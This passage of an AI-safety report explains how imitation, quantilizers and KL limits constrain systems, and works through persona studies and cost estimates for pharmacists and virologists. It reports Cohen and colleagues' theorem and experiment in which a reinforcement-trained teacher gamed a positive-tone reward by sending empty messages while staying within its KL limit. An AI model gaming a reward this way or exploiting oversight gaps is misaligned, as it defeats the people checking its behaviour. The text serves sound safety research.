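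The argument is strongest for extreme requests, such as a request for the greatest electrician who could ever live. A model asked for "a licensed electrician" is less likely to invent one, because its training data contain a great deal of writing by and about real electricians.

### Why an unfamiliar event weakens the restraint

The networks that Rudner and colleagues studied were too certain in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that proper uncertainty creates a different problem. They analyze a system that pursues a high score while a KL limit keeps it close to an ideal imitator of a trusted person. The argument has five steps:

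1. The imitator starts with every computer program that could describe how the person acts. Shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.
2. As the imitator sees more of the person's behavior, programs that predicted it badly lose weight.
3. Every program has a slightly longer twin. The twin makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will pursue the highest score.
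4. Until that event occurs, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can show which is right, so the twin keeps its share of the weight.
5. When the event occurs, the system can act as the twin predicts. This uses up some of the KL limit, but no more than the twin's extra length in bits.

If the twin were only 20 bits longer, its share would be about one in a million, and the system would need a KL allowance of 20 bits. It would use this allowance once and could then pursue the score indefinitely. A realistic twin would be longer, because the extra code must describe the event and the score and search for a good plan. But a per-word limit that looks strict can allow a large total. An average divergence of a thousandth of a bit per word adds up to 1,000 bits over a million words, enough for 125 bytes of extra code.

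The result doesn't depend on how safe the trusted person is. A flawless surgeon and a reckless one would provide the same protection against this failure, since neither has faced the new event. More training data barely helps. It will include some simple events that had never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event that still hasn't happened becomes more complex extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

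Closeness to an imitator doesn't guarantee closeness to the person. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but a good imitator takes it with a probability of 0.5%. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

A quantilizer resists this failure better if it chooses once among plans for its whole lifetime. With q = 0.1, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million twin only to about one in 100,000. But if it quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.5, the permitted increase in probability exceeds a factor of a million after 20 decisions, so in the worst case the twin's behavior could become almost certain.

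### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a student in a written conversation, and a system trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

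The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum score. The first few empty messages used much of the teacher's KL allowance, but later ones used very little because silence had become the pattern of the conversation. With the larger allowance, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into each conversation.

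A KL allowance of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in about 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the system stayed close to the model of human conversation while moving much further from actual human conversation. When another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the trained teacher 85% of the time at the smaller allowance and 89% at the larger one.

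This is good evidence that a system can use a small allowance to lock in behavior that people rarely show. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's most worrying claim, that strategies for getting nearly the maximum score are simple enough for an imitator to assign them meaningful probability, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build, and it shows that dangerous strategies fit within the KL limit, not that training will find them. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

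Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, later defended imitation without any added pursuit of a score. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Their position is consistent with the theorem, in which the danger comes from a system that seeks a higher score where the imitator is uncertain. It supports choosing an expert who is useful enough to copy with little or no selection.

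### Do imagined experts behave like real ones?

The simplest way to have a language model imitate an expert is to tell it "You are an expert in biology" before asking a question. Researchers call this description a persona. A persona that worked well would give the model the expert's knowledge and also the expert's habits, good and bad. Experiments give little evidence that personas add knowledge, and only hints that they pass on habits.

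*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the persona. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none when the persona matched the topic of each question fairly closely. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with very specialized experts and improved on half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

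Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested small models on a large multiple-choice exam and on how often they refused harmful requests. The safety columns below average three sets of such requests:

| Model | Exam accuracy, no persona | Exam accuracy, matched persona | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, average of 12 personas | Refusals, safety persona |
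|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The safety gains come from a "safety monitor", a persona in which the model is told to look for potential harm, although the paper's title suggests that expert personas make models safer. In the safety monitor's largest reported gain, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9% on a set of 79 requests, which is 14 more refusals. On average, the 12 personas, eight of which are subject experts, hardly changed the refusal rate. A designer who gives a model the persona of a mathematician or scientist shouldn't expect the same benefit.

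Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona there, a generic helpful assistant, had probably disrupted how the model chose among the answers, not just its knowledge. Llama also lost about 14 points on both science and humanities questions, where the personas were experts in those fields. The last two models in the table had lost their safety training when developers retrained them for reasoning, and no persona restored it.

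Open-ended questions produced a different pattern. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, using roles such as cardiologist and economist. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
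| Detailed role, matched by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 |
| Detailed role, chosen by another model | 4.00 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The roles made answers sound more expert without making them more accurate. The safety score fell slightly with a general expert role and rose slightly with a detailed one. Xiao and colleagues found that answers with roles often contained extra caveats, so the higher safety scores may partly reflect those caveats rather than better advice.

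### Emergency doctors and borrowed confidence

The best hint that a model can pick up a profession's habits comes from medicine. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models on deciding whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department, using 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or ministroke and 201 routine cases. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones.

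A model could produce this result just by choosing "emergency" more often, and medical personas did raise the share of patients sent for emergency care by up to 21 percentage points. Real emergency doctors may also choose it more often because so many of their patients are seriously ill. But no human doctors judged the same cases, so the experiment can't show whether the models matched real doctors or a popular idea of them.

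Abdullahi and colleagues also described the physician as "cautious" or "bold". With the largest model, HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious physician sent 72% of patients for emergency care and the bold one 69%. With MedGemma-27B, the order reversed, at 85% for the cautious physician and 87% for the bold one. Adding the word "cautious" therefore doesn't reliably make an imagined expert safer. The more specific descriptions suggested earlier, such as a pilot at an airline that monitors its approaches, pick out safer people, but a model may not respond to them as intended either.

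Three clinicians compared some of the models' answers to patients' questions about medical safety. When they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical persona's answer 77.5% of the time. They agreed with one another only moderately and saw only cases where three AI judges had already agreed on a preference.

Language models answering as experts seem to take on an expert's confidence, but they may not gain an expert's better estimates. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave science questions to Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" and lower confidence as a "layman", while their accuracy stayed about the same. The human experts that McKenzie and colleagues tested were also overprecise, but their estimates were closer to the truth than novices' were.

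Models also start out more overconfident than people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and were far less overconfident than any model of similar accuracy. Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence on hard questions by using one prompt to get a model's answers to ten questions and a separate prompt to get its estimate of how many it could answer.

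All of these experiments used small or older models, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. They also measured answers to questions, not conduct over a long job. None tested whether a model imitating a pilot skips the control check as often as real pilots do. Until someone measures that, a profession's record of errors and violations is at best a starting estimate for a model that imitates it.

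A persona can fade over a long job. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) held conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models playing fictional characters. At the start, the models complied with harmful requests more often in character than they did without a persona. As the conversations went on, they drifted back toward their usual behavior, especially when users gave them practical tasks, and refused more harmful requests. The drift made these models safer because the characters had made them less safe. If an expert persona fades in the same way, a system that starts a long job acting like a careful surgeon may finish it acting more like the plain model, whose record the designer never examined.

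## Choosing the expert and deciding: a procedure with worked numbers

Deciding whether to use an expert as a demonstrator requires uncertain estimates about people and about how a model will imitate them. It helps to start with what the system will be able to do, because that can settle the decision early. If no action could cause more than slight damage, the designer doesn't need to estimate how many pharmacists would deliberately poison a patient. For routine work where little harm is possible, the expert is usually the better choice by a wide margin. When severe harm is possible, the choice can depend on figures that are hard to measure, and limiting the system's access may help more than finding a better person to imitate.

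### The decision in six steps

1. Fix the task and the harm ceiling. The designer writes down the target and the most damage that one action could do with the access the system will have. A system that suggests one patient's dose has a much lower ceiling than one that edits the dosing table for a whole hospital. The answer should change if the output turns out to travel further than planned, for example because nurses copy it to other patients.
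2. Choose the reference group, meaning the people whom the description of the demonstrator covers. Recent practice at the same task is a better criterion than years in the profession. The choice should change if another group does comparable work with less harm, or if a model playing the expert behaves unlike real ones.
3. Estimate the costs of errors, violations and deliberate harm separately, for the expert and for an ordinary person. Where the records contain no cases, the designer should use the 3/n limit instead of zero. One confirmed case of deliberate harm can change this estimate more than thousands of uneventful jobs.
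4. Find q. The designer draws actions from the imitation of each person, scores them and counts how many reach the target. This is safe because nobody carries the actions out. A higher target means measuring q again.
5. Test whether harmful actions score well. If they do, the designer should try to repair the score before looking for a different expert.
6. Accept, restrict or reject. The cost ceiling is C/q, the expected cost per action divided by q. If it is below the harm that the designer will tolerate, the expert is acceptable. If not, the designer can narrow the task, reduce the system's access or describe a safer expert, and then repeat the steps. If no restriction is enough, people should keep doing the job.

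### Measuring q and testing the score

If an expert succeeds half the time, scoring 1,000 actions gives q to within about three percentage points. An ordinary person who succeeds on average once in 1,000 actions would probably have zero to three successes in such a sample, too few to tell a q of 0.001 from one of 0.002.

A smaller q is worth using only if it raises the score, because it raises the cost ceiling either way. The score rose as q fell in two of Carey's three games but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. A designer who sees no gain in score should keep the larger q.

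Carey also warns against the common shortcut of picking the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrator. When actions vary continuously, the demonstrator has zero probability of taking any one exact action, so the guarantee doesn't cover the action picked this way.

To test the score, a hospital might take 200 records of harmful dosing errors, hide the outcomes, and score them alongside ordinary doses. With q = 0.5, about 100 would land in the top half if the score were unrelated to the errors. If 180 landed there, selection would make such errors 1.8 times as common. No hospital has 200 records of deliberate poisonings, so testers would have to invent harmful plans and score those. This can show that some harmful plans score well, but not how often a real pharmacist would think of them.

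### Three descriptions of a safer expert

A designer whose first estimate is too high can describe the expert differently before giving up.

| Description | Harm it reduces most | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| An expert working under review | Errors and sabotage that someone else would notice | A reviewer with different faults |
| An expert whose checks and refusals count as part of the work | Violations, and errors that a check would catch | A score that doesn't penalize care |
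| An expert limited to familiar cases | Errors in unusual situations | Recognizing an unusual situation |

The second description is the least demanding, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a pharmacist fills 49 prescriptions out of 50 and phones the doctor about the other one. If the recordings contain only completed prescriptions, they omit the call, and the system fills all 50. If the recordings include such calls but the score counts only completed prescriptions, a quantilizer tends to discard the calls. The designer therefore has to record the calls and give them at least as many points as a routine prescription. Giving them too many points does limited damage when q is large. With q = 0.5, the system could phone the doctor about no more than one prescription in 25.

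Review is more expensive, because asking one model to imagine both the expert and the reviewer adds little if both share its faults. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a kind of review that uses several models. The designer assumes that some number s of the models are safe, without knowing which. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
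2. Calculate how likely each model was to produce that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of them all.
4. If the output fails, start again. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

Suppose a designer has three models and assumes that two are safe. The faulup model gives a harmful plan a 30% probability, and the other two give it one in a million. Picking a model at random would produce the plan 10% of the time. Under consensus sampling, the plan passes only about once in every 100,000 times it comes up, so the chance of returning it is about one in a million per round and at most ten in a million over ten rounds. An ordinary plan to which the models give 20%, 20% and 10% passes 90% of the times it comes up.

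Kalai and colleagues proved that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the method doesn't require anyone to define "harmful" in advance. However, even safe models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text, so the system will often give no answer. The method also discards a brilliant plan that only one model would have produced, because that model could be malicious. It should therefore work better for choosing a dose from a short list than for designing a new vaccine.

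### What an expert's care reveals

Checks and refusals can also teach a system which outcomes are dangerous. If someone always avoids two outcomes, a recording of their behavior doesn't show whether one is a nuisance and the other a catastrophe. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) proposes using the extra care people take when a disaster is possible to tell them apart.

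They tested this in a game on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. A move sometimes goes in a random direction, but the player can give up some of their score to take more care. At care level c, the intended move has probability 1 – 2^(–c), so each extra level halves the chance of a random move.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a player loses one point for each level of care and L points for each fall, and every random move beside the cliff causes a fall. Raising care from level c – 1 to level c then saves L/2^c points on average, so it is worthwhile as long as L/2^c is greater than 1. A player who stops at level 3 must think a fall loses between 8 and 16 points, while one who stops at level 10 must think it loses between 1,024 and 2,048. Both players might take the same route, so we couldn't tell them apart from the route alone.

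Without information about care, a standard method learned from 10,000 computer-generated games that the cliff was bad, but greatly underestimated how bad. With that information, Hanslope and Aitchison recovered the severity from 100 games by a computer player. Ten games by a person gave noisier estimates but still captured the severity of a fall. The standard method also used a version of the game without random moves, so the information about care may not explain the whole difference. The only human player was one of the researchers, who set the level of care directly by holding down a key. In real work, a system would have to infer care from signs such as slower movement.

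The method recovers what the expert believes about the danger, which may be wrong, so careful demonstrators are useful only if their care matches the real danger. The pilots in the Bedford crash had skipped their control check before nearly every flight, so a system that estimated danger from how careful they were would have rated a locked control as a minor problem. Learning from an overconfident expert would lead to the same kind of error.

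### Learning rules that nobody wrote down

Experts also reveal something by the opportunities they pass up. If a pharmacist could save ten minutes by skipping a step and never does, there is probably a rule against it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turned this idea into an algorithm for simulated robots:

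1. From recordings of experts, learn to predict what each action will do.
2. Make small random changes to the experts' actions and predict the results.
3. Keep the changed versions that would have scored higher than the expert, counting the likely effect on later rewards.
4. Treat those versions as probable violations, and train a neural network to recognize situations like them.

This reasoning is provably sound if the expert performs as well as possible within the rules and the predictions are right. Any better alternative must then break a rule, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

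In four simulated mazes, the new method averaged 0.71 on a measure of how well the forbidden areas it inferred overlapped with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main earlier method, averaged 0.43. In five harder robot tasks, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. In one of them, with a four-legged robot, violations fell from about 88 to 3 per 1,000 steps. ICSDICE also needed 200,000 extra recorded steps from systems that might have broken the rules, while the new method learned only from safe behavior.

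This research gives a reason to use experts that is unrelated to their accident rates. Ordinary people pass up many good opportunities because they never thought of them. In the electricity example, a householder who has never compared suppliers would teach the system that switching to a cheaper plan is forbidden, just like running a cable around the meter. An expert knows about both options and rejects only the cable. The opposite problem arises when experts routinely take a shortcut, because the system then learns that no rule forbids it.

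A quantilizer could use these inferred rules to discard probable violations before it selects. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the score is known and that predictions stay accurate away from the recordings. Real experts are also never perfect performers.

A system may also be less safe than its demonstrator's clean record suggests. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) gave their learner 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. A classifier estimated how closely each new situation resembled the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, the learner received a penalty instead of the usual reward, and training lowered its estimates of an action's value toward those in a demonstrated situation.

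| Task | Safety cost, human | Safety cost, reward only | Safety cost, new method | Reward, human | Reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 | 49 | 34 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 | 392 | 29 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 | 299 | 70 | 14.1 | –3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 | 245 | 57 | 7.5 | –0.6 |

The new method was 30% to 92% safer than a system that pursued reward alone, but the people had no violations and did better work on three of the four tasks. If a designer set C to zero, the people's cost, the ceiling C/q would be zero for any q, while the real system's cost was between 29 and 70. C should therefore come from tests of the imitation wherever possible.

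### Acting alone only in familiar cases

Many of these failures happen in situations the expert didn't demonstrate. One remedy is to let the system act alone in familiar cases and have a person handle the rest. Suppose one prescription in ten is unusual, and these account for 60% of the harm. If the system passed all of them to a pharmacist, the harm per prescription it handled would fall to 0.4/0.9, or 44% of its former level. If it recognized only 80% of them and also passed on 5% of the ordinary ones, the harm per prescription it handled would fall to 57%.

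Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that this approach can work even when some mistakes are irreparable. Their system starts with no knowledge and asks a human mentor what to do whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks less and less often.

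The proof assumes the system can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that doing this reliably is a major open problem. Progress can also be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the average shortfall after T decisions shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)). After a million decisions, this factor is 0.03 when n = 1 but still 0.53 when n = 10. Starting with a large set of the expert's recordings would probably help.

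### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that decides when to ask the demonstrator based on disagreement among predictions instead of a measure of similarity. The imitator considers many possible models of the demonstrator and keeps those that remain plausible given what it has seen. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

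| | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 of the pharmacist | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model 2 of the pharmacist | 50% | 50% | 0 | |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0 | 20% |

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the real pharmacist would. It gives dose C zero probability because the pharmacist might never prescribe it.

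An invented example illustrates the method. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and a client leaves after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right pattern. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about 12,300 steps per run contained a client request, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

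The theory guarantees much less than this. It limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If all the models start out equally likely, that limit is more than 10^50 in this example, although the sum could never exceed 32,768. The theorem on rare disasters is also weak. If an event's probability under the demonstrator falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit on its probability under the imitator falls by a factor of roughly eight at best.

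Taking the lowest probability is more useful to a designer than either of these limits. Cohen and colleagues, whose silent teacher exploited an ordinary imitator's uncertainty, propose this cautious imitator as the remedy. They proved that a policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the real person. Similarly, if asking counts as one of the options and the imitator's probability for each action is at most the expert's probability D(a), a quantilizer's probability is at most D(a)/q, so its guarantee covers the real expert and not just a prediction of one.

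Nobody has built a practical version for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the true model. The designer also has to guess the true model's starting weight to set how cautious the imitator is. If the plausible models disagree about everything, the system will only ask the expert what to do, so an expert has to be available.

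### Screening out bad actors

None of these methods would remove a demonstrator who is harmful in ways that look normal. A designer might therefore try to exclude such people, for example by using recordings only from experts who passed a test. Suppose that one expert in 100,000 is a bad actor, and that a test catches 90% of bad actors but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. For a million experts, the result is:

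| | Bad actors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 | 999,990 |
| Rejected | 9 | About 50,000 |
| Remaining | 1 | About 950,000 |

About one in 950,000 of the remaining experts is a bad actor, a 9.5-fold improvement. The test rejects more than 5,000 harmless people for each bad actor it catches. That would be a very bad way to run a profession, but it does a designer little harm unless the test tends to reject the most skilled people.

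If bad actors' plans all score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make those plans ten times as common, which slightly more than cancels the improvement from the test. With q = 0.5, most of the improvement remains.

The 90% figure would also be hard to establish. If researchers had ten known bad actors and the test caught nine, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, which would leave one bad actor in about 210,000. Telling a language model that its imagined expert "has passed a background check" is an even weaker safeguard, since there is no real person to test.

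### Routine dosing

The first worked case is choosing a dose of a common drug for one patient, with a hospital pharmacist as the expert. A reaction that needs treatment counts as 1 and a death as 1,000. All the figures are assumptions:

| | Ordinary person | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 in 100 × 1 = 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 × 1 = 0.001 |
| Violations | 1 in 20,000 × 1 = 0.00005 | 1 in 2,500 × 1 = 0.0004 |
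| Deliberate harm | 1 in 20 million × 1,000 = 0.00005 | 1 in 10 million × 1,000 = 0.0001 |
| Expected cost per dose | 0.0101 | 0.0015 |
| q | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cost ceiling | 0.202 | 0.003 |

The pharmacist is more likely than the ordinary person to break a rule or poison someone, but makes so many fewer errors that the total harm is about a seventh as large. The pharmacist also needs less selection, which widens the gap between their ceilings to a factor of 67. If harm is unrelated to score, the total harm stays at 0.0101 for the ordinary person and 0.0015 for the pharmacist, so the pharmacist still does better.

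Suppose the designer will tolerate a cost of 0.01 per dose. The pharmacist is acceptable, and q could fall as low as 0.15 before the ceiling reached the limit. The ordinary person exceeds the limit even without selection. The result depends more on the quality of the imitation than on the pharmacist's character. If the model made ten times as many errors as real pharmacists, its expected cost would be 0.0105 and its ceiling 0.021, both above the limit. The designer should therefore spend the testing budget on ordinary dosing errors, which are common enough to count.

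### Work with a high harm ceiling

The second case is designing a vaccine from a live virus. The virologist has the same one-in-10-million chance of doing deliberate harm as the pharmacist, but could cause damage of 10 million, equal to 10,000 deaths. The expected damage from deliberate harm is therefore 1, and errors and violations bring the total to 1.001. The ordinary person's total stays at 0.0101. These figures are also assumptions, as are the values of q, which are 0.2 for the virologist and either 0.001 or 0.01 for the ordinary person.

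| Assumption | Ordinary person | Virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ceiling, ordinary q = 0.001 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Cost ceiling, ordinary q = 0.01 | 1.01 | 5.0 |
| Virologist's deliberate harm cut tenfold, ordinary q = 0.001 | 10.1 | 0.505 |
| Virologist's deliberate harm cut tenfold, ordinary q = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.505 |
| Harm unrelated to score | 0.0101 | 1.001 |
| Harm unrelated to score, deliberate harm cut tenfold | 0.0101 | 0.101 |

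The virologist has the lower ceiling when the ordinary q is below about 0.002, or one success in 500 actions, as it is at 0.001. At a higher q, such as 0.01, the ordinary person has the lower ceiling. The designer can at least measure q. If 10,000 sampled actions contained ten successes, q would very probably be below 0.0017, which favors the virologist.

Cutting the loss from deliberate harm tenfold gives the virologist the lower ceiling in both cases. Screening as good as the test described above would almost achieve this reduction if all bad actors contribute equally to the harm. But the reduction doesn't settle the choice if harm is unrelated to score, because the ordinary person's expected loss is then still ten times lower.

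That last comparison makes the ordinary person look safer than they are, however, because, like the householder, they are harmless mostly because they don't try. If only one ordinary action in 100 is an attempt to design a vaccine, and all the harm comes from attempts, whether or not they succeed, selection raises the ordinary person's cost to 1.01, almost exactly the virologist's. Scoring invented harmful plans, as in step 5, would give some indication of which assumption is closer to the truth.

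All of the virologist's figures exceed the same limit of 0.01 per action. After the tenfold cut, the ceiling is still 50 times too high, and even copying the virologist without selection gives a figure of 0.101. The virologist would be trustworthy enough only after a thousandfold cut in deliberate harm, and no known test comes close to achieving that.

The designer could instead lower the harm ceiling a thousandfold, for example by letting the system choose only among vaccine components that regulators have already approved. Deliberate harm would then contribute 0.001 instead of 1, and the total would fall to 0.002. If q stayed at 0.2, the cost ceiling would be exactly 0.01. If the restriction halved the virologist's chance of success, the cost ceiling would be 0.02, and people should keep the job.

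Lowering the harm ceiling also protects against disasters that the estimates leave out. A one-in-100-million chance of accidentally releasing a virus, with the same 10,000 deaths, would add 0.1 to the virologist's expected harm. Denying the system access to dangerous components would prevent this accident, which even a more trustworthy virologist could still have.
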